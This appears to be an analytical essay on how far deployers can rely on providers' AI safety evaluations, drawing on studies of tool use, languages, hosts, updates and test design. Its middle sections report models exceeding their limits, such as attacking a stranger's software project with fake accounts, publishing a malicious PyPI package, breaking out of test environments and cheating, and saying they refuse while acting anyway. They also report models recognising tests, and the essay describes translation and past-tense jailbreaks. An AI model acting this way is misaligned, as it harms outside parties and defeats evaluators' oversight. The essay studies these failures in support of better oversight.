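Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools such as one for changing a student's grade. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about 75% and 76% of the requests in chat. With tools, Qwen made an unsafe tool call on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and Llama on 23% of those it had refused, a difference that a deployer could not have seen from their chat scores.

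Command R, which seldom used its tools, had the lowest rate, at 10%. The requests in the versions with tools also named specific tools, so some of the gap may come from this difference in wording.

A model can refuse a harmful request in writing and still carry it out. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. A claims agent that behaved this way might tell a caller that it can't suspend a neighbour's benefits but suspend them anyway. Anyone who checked only its messages would count this as a successful refusal.

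In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found the same problem in six frontier models over 17,420 runs with simulated tools. Most runs used manipulative requests for sensitive data. The table shows how often two of the models made no forbidden tool calls under each of three system prompts.

| Model | Prompt encouraging tool use | Neutral prompt | Prompt telling the model to check authorisation |
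|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 80% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 31% | 73% |

System prompts matter much more here than they did for plain refusals. A deployer that adds "use your tools proactively" to make an agent more helpful could undo much of its safety. Claude's lead came mostly from using tools less often. Under the neutral prompt, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of the runs in which it used at least one tool.

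In most of the fields, the scoring counted any call to a tool that holds sensitive data as forbidden. This strictness doesn't explain the high failure rates, because the scoring flagged only 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software rules, enforced outside the model, that block forbidden tool calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as before, but less personal data leaked. In one run, Claude identified the request as an attempt to manipulate it but still tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The rules blocked the attempt. Without them, those access controls would not have existed, and the deployer would have been relying on the model to refuse. A limit on suspensions that the agency enforces in its own software, like the one planned for the claims agent, doesn't depend on the model's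 judgement.

Harmless tools have a smaller effect. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models that handle images and text simple tools, such as image zoom. With these tools, the models failed to refuse harmful requests 5.7 percentage points more often on average, with increases ranging from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

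Failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose. They were just as common when the zoom tool secretly returned the original picture, which suggests that the extra steps matter more than what the tools return. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. Tests of single answers are therefore a weaker guide to an agent's safety when the agent takes more steps.

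### Languages and users

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little text online. The rate at which requests got past a leading model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. Later tests, mostly in more widely used languages, have found smaller gaps:

- Government AI safety bodies jointly tested two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that safety in every language was within about 10% to 15% of the English results.
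- *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) scored models from 0 to 1 for safety. Adding Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese to English lowered the scores of 12 models by about 0.03 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, while two DeepSeek models improved slightly.
- Among eight speech systems in *RedVox* (2026), 5.1% of responses were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages.

Whether translation makes attacks more or less successful also depends on the model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that attacks on Olmo never succeeded in English but succeeded 13.7% of the time after translation, whereas Llama was most vulnerable in English. An agency that serves Spanish speakers therefore can't estimate a model's safety in Spanish by subtracting a few points from its English score.

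Translating the provider's questions is also not enough on its own. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translations are insufficient and that people still need to check the grading model's verdicts, especially in subtle cases.

Users who write in English can get different treatment too. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked chatbots factual questions along with short descriptions of the person asking. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the person was described as less educated and not a native English speaker, and 3.6% when there was no description. Many people who ask about benefits would fit the first description. Newer models may do better, but a provider's average score wouldn't reveal this kind of difference between users.

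### Different hosts

Any company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) counted 23 companies selling access to the same DeepSeek model in a sample from late 2025. These companies may differ in price, speed, filters, numerical precision and the longest input they accept. The paper didn't measure safety, but input limits could affect it, for example if a company cuts off the end of a long claim file.

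Some hosts don't appear to run the model as its developer released it. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a mid-2024 audit by Gao and colleagues, in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models produced measurably different outputs from Meta's original weights. Heavier compression could cause this, and some compressed models refuse far less often.

Unofficial resellers are a bigger problem. *KBF* (2026) flagged 12 of 42 services on eleven such platforms as inconsistent with the model they advertised, and ten of the 12 claimed to offer expensive Claude models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared three resellers with the official services and found that 11 of 24 offerings failed an identity test. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another attack, one reseller's GPT-5-mini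 scored twice as high as OpenAI's, though both scores were low.

These results don't apply to established cloud companies that document where their models come from, and a public body would normally buy access from one of these companies. It should still ask what precision the host runs the model at and which filters it applies.

### Safeguards that belong to the product

In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received perfect scores because filters on the companies' services blocked every harmful prompt before it reached the model. The scores are good evidence about those services, but no evidence about how the models would respond if a request got past the filter or if a deployer used the same model through a service without one. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 18 models on biology questions, similarly attributes differences in refusals more to how users reach a model than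 to its weights.

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that two of its products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, have the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Results from testing Fable's refusals in these fields therefore wouldn't carry over to Mythos, even though the two have the same weights.

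A dispute over election information shows how hard it can be to tell which safeguards a test included. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, about 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and the rate for Claude was one in three. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the website.

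If Anthropic is right, the test was partly unfair as a test of Claude's website but fair as a test of products that other organisations build through the developer interface. The benefits chatbot is one of those products, and its users ask similar questions about dates and eligibility. If the testers are right, the website's safeguards did little for this kind of question. Either way, the agency has to find out which safeguards come with the interface it pays for.

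### Silent updates and fixed versions

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's later account shows how a model can pass its tests and still get worse. The new version did well in automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a deployer relying on ChatGPT's earlier results would have had no reason to test again that weekend.

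Deployers that connect to a model through a developer interface can often prevent this by choosing a dated version, which the provider promises not to retrain. This is called pinning. It keeps the weights the same, so the agency can combine clean test results from several rounds and decide for itself when to move to a new model. Pinning still leaves several gaps:

- The provider can change its filters, which sit outside the weights.
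- The software that runs the model can develop faults. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three such faults had degraded some of Claude's answers over several weeks. At the worst hour, one of them sent 16% of requests for one model to the wrong servers.
- The agency's own documents, tools and users keep changing.
- Attackers learn new techniques, and an old version may not receive the fixes that newer ones do.
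- Providers eventually retire old versions, and the agency then has to test a large change all at once, perhaps to a deadline it didn't choose.

The agency could catch some of these by sending the pinned model the same 50 questions every morning and investigating if the answers shifted.

### A precedent from hospitals

A sepsis model used in hundreds of US hospitals is an example of what can happen when buyers rely on a vendor's test results. The model warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software, sold the model and had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health organisations.

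*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures and 50% by chance. At the alert setting studied, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

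Epic objected that the researchers hadn't adjusted the model to their hospital as the company advised. By that argument, the vendor's figures did not apply automatically to each customer. In 2022, STAT, a health news outlet, reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on a hospital's own patients before use. Epic also reduced the model's reliance on orders for antibiotics, which often show that a doctor already suspects an infection. Lyons and colleagues (2023) later tested the original version in nine hospitals in one network. Scores on the same measure ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, so a result from any one hospital would have been misleading for some of the others.

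*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model's success at one hospital can't establish that it is reliable at another, because patients, equipment and working habits differ and keep changing. It therefore recommends that each hospital test a model on its own data before using it and at intervals afterwards.

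The main objection is that small hospitals have few specialists and, for rare conditions, few cases. Deployers of language models have a further difficulty because nobody automatically records that a chatbot gave a pensioner the wrong date, whereas hospital records eventually show who had sepsis. The claims agent is easier to validate because officials can decide a sample of the same claims without seeing its answers.

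### Which results carry over

The table orders common provider results from those that carry over best to those that carry over worst.

| Provider's result | What the deployer changes | How well the result carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in chat | System prompt | Fairly well, though the refusal rate itself moves |
| Refusal rate in English | Another widely used language | Often within a few points, with some large exceptions |
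| Refusal rate without documents | Retrieved documents | Poorly if the documents contain harmful answers; otherwise it depends on the model |
| Accuracy on the provider's own cases | A new population of users | Unreliably, as Epic's customers found |
| Refusal rate in chat | Tools that can act | Very poorly |

Any of these results may also not carry over if the deployer reaches the model through a service with different filters. The meeting summaries depend mostly on the results in the upper rows, so Deployer A can make good use of the provider's evidence after checking its own prompt and languages. The claims agent depends on the result in the last row, so the 98 refusals are almost no evidence that it won't suspend the wrong payment.

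## How far can a provider's own results be trusted?

Even if the three deployers changed nothing about the model they rent, the provider's 98 refusals would help them only if the test predicted how the model behaves in real use and the provider published enough for others to judge the test. In the summer of 2026, several tests of leading models showed that such tests can be poor predictors of behavior in real use.

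### Models that notice the test

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can read this chain of thought. It increasingly includes remarks that the task looks like a test. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that it had put an AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was. AISI said the agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

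A model's awareness that it may be in a test can distort the result in either direction. A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may do things it would not do to real people, so the test makes it look worse than it is. If a model's reasoning mentions that it may be being tested, it may behave better than usual and look safer than it is.

### AISI's July incident

In late July 2026, AISI was running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. To measure what the models could do, the institute had given them internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the technical report on his weblog as saying that the institute found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts.

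Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the owner to accept it, but the attack failed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run from just before the attack, using simulated responses so that nothing reached the internet. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would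 harm someone. But even with 16 additions, it attacked in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, the models said attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on how the researchers worded the question. When they asked only whether the owner was real, three models showed a clear gap.

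Like refusals in chat, good answers to direct questions may be poor evidence of what a model does in the middle of a long, difficult task. The benefits agency would learn more by giving its claims agent a claim with no evidence for suspending payment, and watching what it did, than by asking it whether suspending a payment without evidence is wrong.

### Scores from 100 simulated exercises

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, two to five times each, to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its chain of thought.

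| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

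The two zeros have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly held back for the right reasons. But the newer Anthropic models also remarked that the exercise might be a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

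Opus 5.5 had 300 runs without an attack. By the 3/n rule, that would normally rule out an attack rate above 1% in exercises like these, but that holds only if the model would act the same way when it did not suspect a test.

GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. The 32% may overstate what it would do on a real network, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included a correct statement that its tool results were fake.

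Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. In July, Mythos 5's reasoning described its setting as simulated when its target was real. Deployers can apply this advice to a provider's results by giving failures full weight and being more sceptical of passes.

Tests can be more realistic than these. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup whose runs the models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment. Deployers have an advantage in making tests realistic, because the benefits agency can test its agent on real claim forms with the names removed, which the provider cannot do.

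Cheating can also distort a score. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recounts how, in July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a hacking test called ExploitGym and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. The same month, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability. A high score may therefore not reflect the skill the test was meant to measure.

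### What Anthropic's tests had missed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, all in exercises from one outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

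Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that could not be solved within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. When it built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

Anthropic's rates for its newer models were much higher than AISI's:

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
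|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and the program that ran its exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates or ranking. Still, Mythos 5 ranked first by a wide margin and Opus 4.8 second in both tests. This suggests that a provider's results may be more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often failures happen.

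Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also points out that its product safeguards were off. Its cybersecurity filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and the filter that checks actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

Mythos 5 also behaved this way outside hacking. In ordinary software and data tasks that it could not finish within its limits, it tried to get past those limits in 59% of runs. The claims agent could face a similar situation if settling a claim required a record that it was not allowed to open. The agency should include some claims like this in its tests.

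Anthropic's account also shows how commercial judgement can affect what a provider does with a result. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish a task. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. An outside evaluator might have made the same decision, but would have had no commercial interest in the release.

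Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation. In July, it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models' reasoning described the internet as simulated. In September, it concluded that the reasoning was biased towards that belief and said it should not have made such strong claims. Its openness is a reason to trust it more than a company that reports nothing, but a deployer who read only the July account would have misjudged the risk.

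### Outside evaluators

One remedy is to have someone other than the provider run the tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

- Black-box evaluators can send requests and read the outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought.
- Grey-box evaluators also see some of the model's internal signals and receive substantial information about it.
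- White-box evaluators can examine all of the model's internals and train it further.

Evaluators with little access may miss dangerous abilities or overestimate them. Many have only black-box access and a few days to work. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Outside evaluators still had little time to test models in 2026. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra but got four, and it tested less than it had planned, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

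Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR, a non-profit evaluator, disclosed that free use of companies' products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, though it takes no other payment. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would get employee-like access. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR found that neither company mentioned the possible conflict in its press release.

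Companies may not act on what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) reviews 449 evaluation reports on leading models. Of 179 findings that the researchers judged to involve significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. The researchers counted only steps that the company had publicly linked to the finding, so companies may have fixed more problems without saying so. A deployer that reads about a flaw in an outside report still has to ask the provider whether the version it rents has been fixed.

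### What model cards leave out

Deployers usually see a provider's results in a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, which hosts models for anyone to download. All but two had a card, and 75% of the 500 had safety-related content. The researchers identified this content by keywords, including "capabilities" and "availability", so a card could match without reporting any test. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation.

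Many model cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" but do not explain what the developer tested or how the model failed. They also rarely disclose whether the developer used another company's model in training, for example to write training examples, so a deployer can't tell where the model's refusal behavior came from.

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card whose safety results apply only to the release and checkpoint (saved version of the weights) that the developer tested. Under their proposal, anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations.

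The rule fits the evidence on fine-tuning, which raised or lowered attack success by amounts that nobody could reliably predict. It may be too strict for light compression, which hardly changed refusals in small models. It is too loose for deployers who add tools, because tools can greatly change a model's behaviour even though the weights, and so the checkpoint, stay the same.

The proposed card includes the size of the test set, the date and known gaps, but it makes benchmark scores optional and leaves out the number of failures. It is also not meant for hosted models like the one our three deployers rent. The table gives an invented example of what the deployers would need to know about the 98 refusals.

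| Item | Example of a useful entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Version dated June 3, uncompressed, on the provider's own service |
| Safeguards switched on | None; a second run with the input filter on is reported separately |
| Test set | English requests for help with weapons, one message each, kept out of training |
| Sample size | 100 different requests, each sent five times |
| Failure counts | Two requests got a harmful answer at least once; the model refused eight of 100 harmless requests |
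| Date | June 10–12, 2026 |
| Known gaps | No tools, long conversations or Spanish; the model's reasoning mentioned a test in 31 of 500 runs |

Sample size and failure counts matter because a percentage alone doesn't show how strong the evidence is. If a 98% refusal rate comes from 49 refusals out of 50, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%, compared with about 3% if it comes from 980 out of 1,000.

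Deployers need results both with and without safeguards, because a filter alone can produce a perfect score. If the provider publishes only one set, the deployer should at least know which.

### Why deployers still need providers

Few deployers could do what Anthropic did after its incidents. It searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It also studied the models' internal activity, which a customer of a hosted model cannot see. A benefits agency also has no expertise in weapons, and having every agency acquire it would be a poor use of public money.

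Providers also have good reasons not to publish everything. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and inflate those models' scores. A list of successful attacks would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues warn that even trusted evaluators could leak ways around a provider's filters, and that supervising them takes staff time. They suggest temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and controlled access without handing over the weights.

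These reasons do not justify a sparse model card. A provider can publish the version, safeguards, number of tests, failures, date and gaps without revealing the test questions. It could also describe the test set's topics and languages, print a few sample questions, and let an outside evaluator read the rest in confidence. AISI and Anthropic did something similar after the July incident, when a small group at each organisation read the full transcripts and a larger group read redacted copies.

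Critics of mandatory disclosure argue that people often ignore the information and that producing it is costly. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of model cards are technically capable. That is true of many software companies, but a small public body may have nobody who can interpret the table above.

### One outside test for many deployers

With a shared outside evaluation, many deployers could rely on one test run by an evaluator that does not sell the model. Governments already do this for some risks. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. AISI also takes part in an international network that works on common testing methods.

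The July incident shows that a public evaluator can make serious mistakes. AISI has since tightened its security and monitoring. Its later study also relied on a provider's model. Opus 5 ran the simulated exercises and classified the results, including its own, which it might have judged leniently. Both AISI's study and Anthropic's found that Mythos 5 behaved worst. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the July run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time. Still, checking a sample with a grader from another company would take little work.

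The bigger limitation is that government institutes concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so their reports won't show whether a chatbot gives pensioners the wrong deadline. To fill this gap, benefits agencies could jointly pay an evaluator to keep a private, regularly updated set of questions and claims in several languages, and to run it on every new version of the models they rent. If ten agencies shared the 3,000 tests needed to rule out a 0.1% failure rate, each would pay for 300. Each agency would still have to test its own tools and instructions.

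Evaluators would also need enough time and a company willing to respond. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the size of the change, with black-box access for a minor update and deeper access for a large jump in ability. In September, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with independent evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that only a legal requirement would change the balance of power. But large customers also have some power. A group of public bodies could require, as a condition of purchase, that an evaluator gets 20 business days with each major version and that the provider answers the findings in writing.

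## When do inherited results justify less testing?

Suppose that a provider has published the version, safeguards, failure counts and date for every test, and that an outside evaluator has checked them. The deployer still has to decide which of its own tests it can shrink or drop. The argument for testing less has five premises:

1. The provider tested the risk that concerns the deployer.
2. The test was sound.
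3. The deployed system is the same as the tested one in every respect that affects the result.
4. Nothing relevant has changed since the test.
5. Repeating the test would add little.

Even when a provider's test result applies to a deployer's system, repeating the test may add useful information. For example, 100 provider tests without a failure might apply fully to the benefits chatbot but still be far too few to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%.

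### Which premises hold

Tests of hazardous knowledge, such as whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, usually satisfy most of the premises. Providers that signed the EU Code must test for this risk. Searching the benefits agency's files gives the model no such knowledge, and retraining it on old claims probably wouldn't either. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), experts generally accept that fine-tuning doesn't raise a model's general capabilities much, though it can make a big difference on narrow tasks. A company that retrained the model on chemistry papers therefore couldn't rely on the provider's result.

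Tools can also raise a model's capabilities. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on techniques such as tool use and step-by-step prompting. Most of these techniques improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A deployer that gives its model laboratory software should find out whether the provider tested the model with similar tools.

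The provider's result also has to concern what the model can do. If the provider found that its model could help with a weapon but that trained refusals stop it from doing so, the result depends on those refusals, which fine-tuning and tools can weaken.

For inherited results on hazardous knowledge, the assumption most open to doubt is that the original test was sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models can answer multiple-choice benchmarks through shortcuts, and that phrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. But a benefits agency that reran the same benchmark would repeat its flaws, and it has nobody who could write a better one.

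Inherited results usually don't justify less testing for harms specific to one use, because the provider usually hasn't tested for them. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for testing applications, points out that the same self-harm test can give different results for a plain model and for a cooking assistant built on it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that many harms have meaning only in a specific context. For example, a deadline that is right for one pensioner may be wrong for another, depending on the agency's rules.

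Most provider tests also leave out the user and the product. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that these tests use isolated prompts and don't account for who is asking or why. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that access to search changes a model's output. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, and concluded that the harm rarely came from the model alone. For example, a companion chatbot could pass a test of each message and still make a child emotionally dependent on it over several weeks.

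| Premise | Test of weapons knowledge | Test for wrong benefit deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| The provider tested the risk | Usually, if it signed the EU Code | Almost never |
| The test was sound | Open to doubt, but the deployer can't do better | There is no test to judge |
| The deployed system is the same | Yes, unless the deployer adds relevant data or tools | No, because answers depend on the agency's documents and instructions |
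| Nothing has changed | True until the next model version | False whenever the benefit rules change |
| Repeating the test would add little | Usually true | False |

### The case for relying on the provider

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg defend duties for model developers on the principle, from the economics of law, that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should have to do so. The developer has the greatest technical capacity to build in safeguards, generally at the lowest cost. If it does, a thousand companies that use the model don't each have to add their own.

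Duplicate tests add up quickly. By late 2023, more than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, according to Williams and colleagues. If each had run 3,000 tests for the same weakness in the same model, they would have sent more than 54 million requests and learned nearly the same thing.

Many deployers would also do the work badly. Williams and colleagues point out that companies building on someone else's model may know too little about how it was made to identify the risks they have created. They also worry about requiring many more organisations to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Qualified people are scarce, and regulators would have less time to examine each case.

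Providers could make their results easier to inherit. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require "buffers", meaning that a provider allows for the changes its customers are likely to make and tells them the limits of that allowance. If the provider in our example had run its refusal test with a dozen typical system prompts and three kinds of tool, the benefits agency could compare its own set-up with those. Williams and colleagues accept that no provider can foresee every modification.

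Neither paper concludes that deployers should stop testing. Hacker and Holweg want the provider to test the original model on standard benchmarks, and the company that adapts it to test the adapted version in its intended context with measures suited to that context.

### The case against

If thousands of deployers rely on one test, a mistake in it affects all of them. Using another company's model as a grader doesn't fully solve this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether models with the same developer or basic design share more errors. If an agency grades its chatbot with a rival company's model, the grader may make the same mistakes as the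 chatbot.

Some failures can't be traced to a single party. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison between AI supply chains and a blended soup, in which nobody can pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong. They note that downloading an open model solves only part of the problem, because the software around it may still be opaque. The chain can also be longer than the deployer realises. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) warns that no mechanism exists for evaluating modified versions of an open model before people use them.

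Relying on others' tests can also make it less clear who is responsible for a failure, since the provider can blame the deployer's choice of use and the deployer can point to the provider's testing. Hacker and Holweg would settle such disputes by running the same tests on the original and adapted models, and holding the company that adapted the model responsible if only the adapted version produces the harmful output. A deployer that has skipped this comparison will find it hard to show that the fault predated its changes.

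These objections apply most strongly when a deployer skips tests that the provider never ran. They give less reason to repeat the provider's own tests, since 18,000 deployers running the same flawed benchmark would all get the same flawed result. The hard cases are those where the provider tested roughly the right question on roughly the right system, as with the 98 refusals and the benefits chatbot.

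### Partial credit

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they want to reuse data from an earlier trial in a new one. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, multiplies the influence of the earlier data by a weight between 0 and 1. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) explains that the earlier data have no influence at a weight of 0 and count in full at a weight of 1.

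The method is simple for tests without failures. If a system fails with probability p, it passes all of the provider's 10,000 tests with probability (1 − p)^10,000. The power prior raises this to the power w, which gives (1 − p)^(10,000w). Multiplying by (1 − p)^n, the probability of passing n local tests, gives (1 − p)^(n + 10,000w). The provider's results therefore count as 10,000w extra tests:

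effective tests = local tests + w × provider's tests.

Suppose the agency needs 3,000 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, the provider has 10,000 clean tests, and w is 0.1. The provider's results count as 1,000 tests, so the agency has to run 2,000 of its own.

The formula provides no basis for choosing 0.1, and the choice matters a great deal. The last column of the table shows the chance that the agency wrongly clears a system whose true failure rate is 0.1%.

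| w | Tests credited | Local tests left to run | Chance of clearing a system that fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 2,500 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 0 | 100% |

*Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) describes a 2020 proof that, in many standard settings, a trial can't use outside data to detect more real effects without raising its maximum rate of false positives. Researchers can avoid this only by assuming something about how similar the outside data is to the trial's own. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) calls this well known and asks what scientific justification for borrowing outside data could then remain.

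The agency wants to know whether its chatbot fails as rarely as the provider's model did, so assuming a value such as w = 0.1 presupposes part of the answer. A wrong assumption can also make the test unreliable. In simulated trials, *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) found that a fixed weight of 0.5 worked well when the two data sources matched, but that the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% as they diverged.

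### Using a sample to set the weight

The agency can replace part of the assumption with a measurement by sending some of the provider's test requests to both the original model and its own chatbot. It should choose harder requests that the original model sometimes fails over requests it always passed, because a chatbot that fails 0.1% of the time would still pass 500 of the latter in a row 61% of the time.

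Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula that turns the difference between the two systems into a weight. For results that are either pass or fail, let N be the number of provider's tests and E the number of tests they should count as. Then

1/E = 1/N + 2D, and w = E/N.

D measures how far apart the two failure rates are. If the original model fails with probability p₀ and the deployed system with probability p, then

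D = p₀ ln(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)),

which is zero when the rates are equal.

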